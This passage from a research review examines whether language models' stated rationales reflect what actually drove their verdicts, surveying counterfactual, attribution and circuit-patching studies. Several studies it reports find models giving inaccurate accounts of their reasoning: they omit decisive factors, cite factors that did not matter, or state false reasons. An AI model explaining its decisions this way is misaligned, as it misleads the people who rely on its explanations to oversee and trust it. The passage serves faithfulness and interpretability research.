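Without the expert's opinion, the models would usually have chosen a different option, so any other reasons they gave were not enough by themselves. Most of these omissions therefore cannot be excused on the ground that a case may offer several adequate reasons. The result shows that rationales can omit a decisive factor, but it does not show that the wording of the request determined what they cited, because Eftekharizadeh asked for the explanation in only one way ("Why did you choose (X)? Because").

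### Thirteen ways to ask for three reasons

Before the main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 formats for requesting the three reasons. The list could be numbered, lettered or bulleted. The tone could be neutral, assertive, Socratic or analytical, and the answer could be plain text, labelled sections, step-by-step reasoning or JSON. Twelve formats let models name factors freely, and three of those included a notice that the answers would be evaluated. The remaining format required names from a fixed list.

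Positional instability is the share of the three positions whose text changes when the same input is run again. In the advisor task, it was 0.929 with free naming and 0.235 with the fixed list, using prompts that otherwise matched. In prompt monitoring, the corresponding figures were 0.858 and 0.240.

These figures come from reruns within a format, so they do not measure whether a model that cites income in a numbered list would cite debt in a bulleted one. Positional instability is in effect the rerun baseline for comparing formats.

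The fixed list has one name for each factor, so part of the drop also comes from synonyms no longer counting as changes. Sorting the free-text names into the same 18 categories would show how much of the drop was real, but the researchers don't report doing this.

Part of the remaining instability comes from the order in which the model cites factors. If it cites income, debt and late payments in one run, and debt, income and late payments in the next, two of the three positions have changed, so the instability is 0.67 even though the factor overlap is still 1.

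The same 13 formats, applied to the same cases, could have tested the modest claim well because most of them differ only in tone or layout. Pawar and colleagues used them to choose a stable format, but do not report how the cited factors differed between formats.

### Edits that should reverse the verdict

A model can also explain its verdict by describing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence followed from another. They then had to edit each text as little as possible so that their own label would change. Each model classified its edited text in a fresh conversation, and the study counts an edit as faithful if the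 label changed.

The experiment used three prompts to request the edit. The baseline prompt supplied the original label and asked for an edit. The chat-history version kept the classification and the edit in one conversation. The rationale-guided version first asked the model to list the words that had caused the label, then told it to change only a minimal set of those words. In the paper's example, the model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage" as the reasons for calling a review negative, then rewrites the sentence to describe the film as engaging and enjoyable.

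The rationale-guided prompt produced edits closer to human reasons. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, it had the highest share of edits on words that human annotators marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues also conclude that this prompt made the edits less faithful, and suggest that the rationales may reflect the prompt's structure instead of the model's decision process.

Their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows the average share of edits that reversed the label, calculated from the figures for individual models.

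| Models | Baseline | Chat history | Rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, both tasks | 0.618 | 0.654 | 0.629 |
| Qwen, 14B and larger, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.797 |
| Qwen, 14B and larger, sentence pairs | 0.909 | 0.943 | 0.887 |

Overall, the rationale-guided prompt did slightly better than the baseline and worse than the chat-history prompt. It scored below the baseline in 9 of the 20 combinations, including all six that involved the larger Qwen models. For the larger Qwen models, edits could therefore look more reasonable to people while being less likely to change the verdict, but this was not true of the models in general.

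The lower scores may have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt restricted edits to a minimal set of the listed words. A smaller edit is less likely to reverse a label, even when it targets the right words. The researchers would have to compare edits of equal size to separate the two explanations. Reversing the label also doesn't show that the model correctly identified what had produced the original verdict. For example, replacing every adjective in a hostile review would probably reverse the label, whichever adjective had mattered.

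Model size made a much larger difference than the choice of prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, the smallest Llama model reversed its own label on film reviews 4% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidate answers, such as films, after reading a short profile of each. The models said what was missing from a candidate they had rejected, and Rastogi used those reasons to edit the profiles himself. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B said that the profile of a film it had rejected did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

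Most cases were less responsive. In the first part of the main experiment, which had about 380 cases, adding the missing fact moved the model to the edited candidate in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. This net difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about 5% of cases. It did not replicate in a second group of models, where the counts were 10 and 6, though that group was too small to rule out the effect.

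A switch may show that the fact matters to the model in general, not that its absence caused the original rejection. The model also switched to candidates it had never mentioned more often when they gained the same kind of fact (17 cases) than when they gained an irrelevant sentence (6 cases). Rastogi acknowledges that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the reason was false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

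### Stated and computed effects in credit risk

The study closest in subject to the loan example, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), compares what models said about a factor with a computed estimate of its effect. The researchers asked three small open models to estimate the probability that borrowers would repay, using real records from the lender LendingClub with 21 features each. For 250 loans, they used SHAP, which estimates how far each feature raises or lowers a prediction by swapping in values from other cases in many combinations. Separately, they gave the models each feature's name and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral.

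The detailed comparison of the models' statements with the computed effects covers only two features. For sub-grade, LendingClub's fine-grained credit rating, all three models' statements matched the computed effects. According to all three models' statements, a higher debt-to-income ratio would make repayment less likely. The computed effect agreed for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but at high ratios, debt appeared to raise Gemma-2-9B's estimated likelihood of repayment.

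The abstract concludes that the models' explanations "often fail to align" with the computed effects, but one partial mismatch in six comparisons does not support so strong a claim. The mismatch also involves a feature that had relatively little effect on Gemma's predictions. It had an average effect of 0.019 on the predicted probability, compared with 0.079 for the broader credit grade.

The computed effects have problems too. A loan's sub-grade determines its grade, so swapping one without the other creates impossible loan records, such as one with grade A and sub-grade G5. A model's response to such a record may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

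More importantly, the stated effects are general claims about lending. A model can correctly state that debt makes repayment less likely and still cite debt in a case where debt did not affect its decision. The models wrote a short explanation for each loan, but the published comparison does not use these explanations. The wording of the questions also never changed.

### When a description changes the report

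In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) changed descriptions while keeping the situation the same. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each action, they rated how aversive their current state was, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and relieving "processing strain", but it did nothing to the task.

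After using the relief tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. In every model, a neutral tool that only reported the system's status had a smaller effect. The drop was 0.87 points larger with the relief tool than with the neutral one, and this difference is a better estimate of the description's effect than the full drop, since ratings might fall after any break from failed submissions. The effect was about as large when the relief tool kept its description but gave a neutral reply instead of a reassuring one.

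The models in this experiment described their "processing state" and had no decision to explain, so a lower rating does not show that they changed their reasons for a verdict. It is also debatable whether the ratings should have stayed the same. The tool falsely claimed to have reset that state, so a lower rating could be a reasonable inference from the claim.

Szeider partly addressed this by telling the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Claude never used it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

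Szeider suggests that the ratings may have followed the language of the description, or that the description may have changed something inside the model, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and the ratings accurately reflected that change. Similarly, in the loan case, a new wording may change only the reasons or also the process behind the verdict. But researchers can measure that process from outside the model by altering the applicant's file and checking whether the verdict changes.

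### Measuring influence under both wordings

A decisive test would measure each factor's influence under both the "evaluate" and "review" prompts and check whether that influence changes along with the cited factors. The table shows three possible results, using invented sufficiency scores for the loan applicant's five failings. The score under "evaluate" comes before each arrow, and the score under "review" comes after it. The table assumes that repeated runs of the same prompt always give the same rationale, and that the model approves a blank application, so a refusal must come from the factor left visible.

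| Factor | Wording that produces the citation | Several adequate grounds | Changed decision process | Surface account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | "Evaluate" | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Debt ratio | Both | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Late payments | "Evaluate" | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Short employment | "Review" | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Low savings | "Review" | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

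If the decision process changed, influence moves with the citations. A factor's change in citation is +1 if only the "review" rationale cites it, −1 if only the "evaluate" rationale does, and 0 if both do. Fitting a straight line to the changes in influence against the changes in citation gives

slope = Σ(change in citation × change in influence) / Σ(change in citation)²

For these scores, the slope is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.75. The formula has no terms for averages because both sets of changes average zero. In the other two columns, influence does not change, so the slope is 0.

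Those two columns then differ in how much the factors influence the verdict. If there are several adequate grounds, employment and savings each produce a refusal in 80% of trials, so the "review" rationale cites real reasons. Under the surface account, they almost never produce one, but the rationale cites them anyway. Real results would probably fall between these patterns.

Every run of the test, including those with altered applications, has to include the request for a rationale, because the request can affect the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence or mathematical explanation shifted some models' choices between risky options, while other models' choices stayed stable.

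A test also needs necessity scores, because a factor can matter in combination with others without being enough alone. It needs controls too, such as rerunning the unaltered application and changing a detail that should be irrelevant. Choosing that detail takes some care. In US loan data, *Accept or Deny?* found that the computed influences identified the loan's ID number as a factor in most decisions, though no rationale would be likely to mention it.

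With 50 runs for each score, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of at most 0.1. Five factors, two scores and two wordings would take a modest 1,000 runs per applicant, plus controls. Averaging over many applicants would reduce the number needed for each. The three trials that Pawar and colleagues used would be far too few for a single applicant, since the standard error could reach 0.41.

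Researchers could instead estimate influence from many ordinary decisions. Plunkett and colleagues did this by inferring from models' choices how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In one experiment, the models chose on behalf of imaginary agents they had not been trained on, so the choices reflected their own assumptions about what those agents would want. GPT-4o's reported weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the weights inferred from its choices, rising to 0.71 after training on how to report them. Repeating the procedure under two prompt wordings would show whether reported and inferred weights change together, though it would describe a model's general tendencies better than its treatment of one applicant.

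No published study seems to have run the full test. The entity-resolution study comes close by comparing rankings and their faithfulness across prompts, but it does not test whether each field's influence changed when its rank did. Pawar and colleagues also tried four more elaborate requests for reasons, such as having the model critique and revise its list. None consistently brought the cited order closer to the necessity scores. Pawar and colleagues do not report whether the requests changed those scores, so it is unclear whether the stated reasons changed, the fields' influence changed, or both.

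Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped to predict their behaviour, and the result held when they varied the prompts. This suggests that explanations remain informative under more than one wording, but explanations given under different wordings can be equally useful on average and still cite different factors in individual cases.

The study closest to the full test, *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026), had models judge from 226 students' self-introductions in an online course whether each writer was high or low in extraversion. One prompt asked for a justification with quotations from the text. Another told the model to use only writing style, word choice and language patterns. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of explanations based only on language rose from 50.0% under the first prompt to 67.7% under the second, while the share that mentioned topics such as sport or family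 fell from 50.0% to 31.9%.

They also masked most of the topical words, keeping function words, emotional words and punctuation. If the linguistic prompt had really shifted GPT-4o-mini towards style, masking should have hurt its performance less under that prompt than under a basic one. Instead, the correlation between the model's labels and the students' own questionnaire results fell more under the linguistic prompt (from 0.226 to 0.062) than under the basic one (from 0.209 to 0.103). The model's reasons moved towards style, but its dependence on topical words did not appear to decrease, roughly as the surface account predicts.

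This evidence is only suggestive. The linguistic prompt explicitly changed which evidence the model should use, so it was not a neutral rewording. The basic prompt in the masking test included no request for explanations. One person coded all the explanations, including those for verdicts that may have changed between prompts. The correlations measure how well the labels matched the questionnaires, not how often masking changed a verdict. With 226 students, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the 0.06 difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

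The other models Harbison and Goel tested show no consistent pattern. Across all five models, masking lowered the correlation by an average of 0.09 under the basic prompt and 0.07 under the linguistic one. The drop was larger under the linguistic prompt in two models and smaller in three. Harbison and Goel coded explanations only for GPT-4o-mini, so we cannot tell whether the other four models' reasons changed along with their dependence on topical words.

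## Evidence from computed attributions and model internals

Altering a loan application and rerunning it measures how much each factor influences the verdict, but shows little about how the model reaches it. Researchers can study that process by computing how much each word contributed to the output, or by examining the model's internal states and intervening on them. When a rewording changes the factors the model cites, the new rationale may be accurate if the process changed too. It is harder to defend if the process stayed the same, although it may still be true when the case offers several adequate grounds for the decision.

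### A score for each word

An attribution score is a computed estimate of how much a word or other feature contributed to a model's output. SHAP, the method in the credit-risk study, adds the features in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output:

score(i) = average over all orders of [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before feature i, and f is the model's output when it is given only the features in brackets. Suppose a model's probability of answering "deny" is 0.2 with income and debt both hidden, 0.7 with only income visible, 0.8 with only debt visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Income adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.3. Debt adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. The two scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

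A program calculates attribution scores from the model's outputs, without the model writing an explanation. If paraphrasing a case changed the scores but not the verdict, that change could not come from how the model words its reasons. Computed explanations, not only self-written ones, would then shift with the case's wording, and so would a rationale that always cited the highest-scoring words.

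In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP scores for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, small models from 2018 and 2019 that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers gave each word a 20% chance of being swapped for a synonym and recomputed the scores. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of pairs of reviews with the same label.

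Replacing words with synonyms lowered this measure by 9 to 23% in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and split. For BERT on one set of test reviews, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095 (p = 0.021).

However, the measure compares different reviews with each other, not a review with its own paraphrase. Two negative reviews of different films have little text in common, which may be why the similarity was so low to begin with. The drop therefore shows that the scores of reviews with the same label became slightly less alike, but it doesn't show how much the explanation of any one verdict changed. The measure also used the dataset's label where one existed, which may differ from the label the model gave.

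It is also doubtful that the scores identified what drove the verdicts. Masking the five highest-scoring words lowered BERT's confidence in its verdict by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, and RoBERTa's by about 0.2 points. A better test would compare each review with its own paraphrase, keep only the pairs whose verdict stayed the same, and recompute the scores for the original text to see how much they vary when the wording doesn't change.

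### Circuits and activation patching

Attribution scores relate a model's inputs to its outputs without describing what happens in between. Research on model internals looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of the model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. The components in each layer are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

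Activation patching tests what a component does by swapping its internal state between runs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the usual procedure, which takes three runs. In the loan example, a researcher would first run the original low-income application and save the model's internal states. The second run would use a copy with a high income. The third would use the high-income copy again, but with one component's state replaced by its saved state from the low-income run. The effect of the component is

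effect = P("deny") in the patched run − P("deny") in the high-income run

If the probability of "deny" is 0.30 with the high income and 0.75 after the swap, the effect is 0.45, so the component carries income information that affects the verdict. Restoring a state in this way tests whether the component is sufficient, while putting a high-income state into the low-income run tests whether it is necessary. These tests follow the same logic as the necessity and sufficiency scores, except that the researcher changes the model's internal state instead of the application.

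A large model has too many connections to patch one by one, so most studies estimate the effect of patching each connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a component. They keep the connections with the largest estimated effects. To compare two circuits, they apply the overlap formula for cited factors to the connections kept in each.

### Rewording an instruction to a judge

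*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* includes one of the most neutral rewordings in this literature. The researchers traced the circuits that models used to rate sentences from 1 to 5, then traced them again after changing the question "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to the command "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In another version, they also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B".

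As a baseline, they split the original cases in half at random and compared the circuits from the two halves. The table shows the percentage overlap between the circuits' 100 strongest connections.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of sentences | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
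| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of sentences | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

The circuits' connections overlapped by an average of 62% after the instruction was reworded and 65% between halves of the data, whereas random sets of connections would overlap by less than 7%. With the 200 strongest connections, the highest overlap after rewording was 74.9%, when Qwen judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers conclude that rewording an instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

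The 62% overlap still reflects some real effect of the wording. The two halves contained different cases, but the reworded prompts presumably presented the same ones, and tracing an unchanged prompt on the same cases should give almost the same circuit. The effect may be slight, though, because the list of the top 100 connections changes whenever connections just above and below the cut-off swap places.

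Renaming the labels had a larger effect, lowering the average overlap to 42%. Circuits for two different rating tasks overlap by 24 to 49%, so by this measure a few new labels changed the circuit about as much as a new task would. Someone rewriting a loan prompt might change "Applicant" to "Customer" without expecting it to matter.

The study's main result concerns answer format. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers found that the circuits for ratings and yes-or-no answers shared a group of components, which they call the Latent Evaluator, in the middle and later layers. Separate components then turned its judgment into a number or a word. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to these final components and argue that the judgment itself stays stable.

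To test this, they took the Latent Evaluator's states from a prompt that produced a high rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that normally gets a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the answer in 66 to 100% of cases, depending on the task. In the other four models, it reversed fewer than 10% of answers in 11 of the 19 combinations tested. The researchers also attribute these failures to the final components, but acknowledge that the evaluator's states might depend on the format. The evidence for a stable judgment is therefore much stronger in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other four models.

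If rationales worked the same way, a model could reach a stable judgment and then misreport its basis when putting it into words, which would fit the surface account. However, the models in this study gave only ratings and labels, not reasons, and the researchers leave open whether written reasoning follows the same pattern.

### Whether a different circuit means a different process

Other studies disagree about how much wording changes circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) traced circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.56 when they randomly resampled the data. The tracing method mattered even more, and in one task, changing its settings produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was 0.09.

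In contrast, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that circuits for the same task can differ greatly between prompts. They traced a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether the model would match a verb to a singular or plural noun. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group, but the overlap between groups was close to zero. Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which may have hidden such differences. But switching templates is often a bigger change than paraphrasing, because a template can change a sentence's structure as well as its wording.

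Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses redundant algorithms for what people would consider a single task. If so, rewording a prompt could change how a model reaches a decision without changing the decision, and the different reasons it gives might each be accurate.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to doubt this inference. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The 75 circuits they extracted looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when they swapped internal states between common and rare tokens.

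Repeated searches with equally common tokens also produced different circuits. A model may have several routes that do the same job, and the search algorithm selects among them. Small differences in the input can then change which connections the algorithm keeps, even though the model computes the same thing.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two separate mechanisms. Low overlap alone is therefore poor evidence of a changed process. A study of rewording also has to check whether the circuit from one wording works under the other. Wu and colleagues describe one case where this transfer failed. They patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones.

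*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that the process can change, because it examines what information passed along the connections. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2's circuits varied with the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's varied instead with smaller changes of wording. The same attention heads received different information in different groups of prompts, which the researchers interpret as distinct ways of identifying the name.

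All these tasks are far simpler than judging a loan application. They usually have one right answer that depends on one or two words, and most of the models are tiny by current standards. The results show that wording can sometimes change the process behind an answer, but not how often it does so when a large model weighs several factors.

### Changing one word of a persona

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of a single word in prompts that told Llama-3.2-1B to answer multiple-choice questions as a certain kind of student, such as a "good student", a "dumb student" or an "Asian student". The personas had small effects on average. The probability of the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with negative descriptions than with positive ones.

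For each pair of personas, researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly as the first persona and incorrectly as the second. They then inserted internal states from the correct run into the incorrect one. The swap helped most in MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP layer, replacing the state at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as replacing the states at every word.

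The early layers had no direct effect on the output, so their influence must have passed through later ones. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers process the meaning of the persona word and that the middle attention layers use this information to produce an answer. Several attention heads also gave more weight to the persona word when it referred to race.

Of the study's persona pairs, "good" and "sharp" come closest to a neutral rewording. Swapping states between them had noticeably less effect than swapping between most other pairs, in this model and two others. This fits the margin argument, since a small internal difference was enough to change the answer on these questions.

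A word in the instruction can therefore affect how a model reaches its answer as well as how it words the response. But the researchers patched only cases where the answer had changed, so the study cannot show whether the process also changes when the answer stays the same. They could have tested this by running the same patches on questions that both personas answered alike. They also collected no rationales, so their results cannot explain why two models in the earlier persona study cited largely the same words whichever persona they adopted.

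### Different internal states behind the same answer

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at unchanged answers in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They gave models questions about images, then altered the image while keeping the question the same. Some changes were minor, such as shifting or rotating the image, while others placed text on it, such as "Answer is X". They measured how far the model's internal states moved after each change and compared this with the distance between states for unrelated images.

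For Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the image moved the internal state by 4% of that distance on average, and rotating the image moved it by 9%. Adding text moved the state by 78%, although the answer changed in only 19% of trials.

The averages include the 19% of trials where the answer changed, but those trials probably can't account for all the movement. If the internal state had not moved in the other 81%, its average movement in the 19% would have to be about four times the distance between unrelated images. It therefore seems likely that the internal state often moved considerably while the answer stayed the same.

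The 78% figure probably overstates the change in how the model decided. It comes from states recorded while the model was writing a free response, so it partly reflects differences in what the model wrote. Before the model wrote anything, the states with and without the added text were fairly similar (cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.92). Text that names an answer is also closer to a new instruction than to a paraphrase. Random text and empty boxes changed only 6% and 4% of answers.

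Wani and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and did not test what caused the answers. A model's internal state contains much that is irrelevant to the choice, including the fact that the picture now has writing on it. The state could therefore move a lot while the decision process stayed the same, just as a large distance between hidden states only loosely limits how far a rewording can shift the next token's probability. The study is a good reason not to infer a stable process from a stable answer, but it doesn't show that the grounds for the answer changed.

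### Recording internals and rationales together

At least one study has applied activation patching to both a model's answers and its explanations. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) had Gemma-2 models answer a question and then explain the answer. For each input token and each layer, they measured how much restoring the original internal state affected the answer and, separately, the explanation. They then compared the two sets of effects by cosine similarity.

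A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation depend on the same tokens and layers in the same proportions. On commonsense questions, scores ranged from 0.13 for the smallest base model to 0.39 for the 9-billion-parameter chat model. The chat version scored higher than the base version at all three sizes.

These scores suggest that answers and explanations have partly different causes, but they are an incomplete test of faithfulness because they don't account for what the explanation claims. If a loan applicant's income strongly affects both the answer and the explanation, the score could be high even though the explanation cites only debt. An accurate explanation could also score well below 1, because writing whole sentences may require parts of the model that a one-word answer doesn't use.

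Yeo and colleagues used a single template for each task, so they did not test rewording. No published study seems to have recorded internals and rationales under two neutral wordings and kept only the cases where the verdict stayed the same. Researchers could extend Yeo and colleagues' method to do this by computing the verdict and rationale grids under each wording and coding the cited factors. If the verdict grids matched but the rationale grids differed, the rewording would have affected the explanation separately from the decision. Researchers would still need sufficiency scores to tell whether the newly cited factors were adequate grounds.

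The experiment would require models whose internal states researchers can read and alter. Outside researchers cannot do this with GPT-4.1, Claude and the other closed models that supplied much of the evidence on rationales. As a result, the most detailed evidence about internals currently comes largely from different models than the evidence about written reasons.
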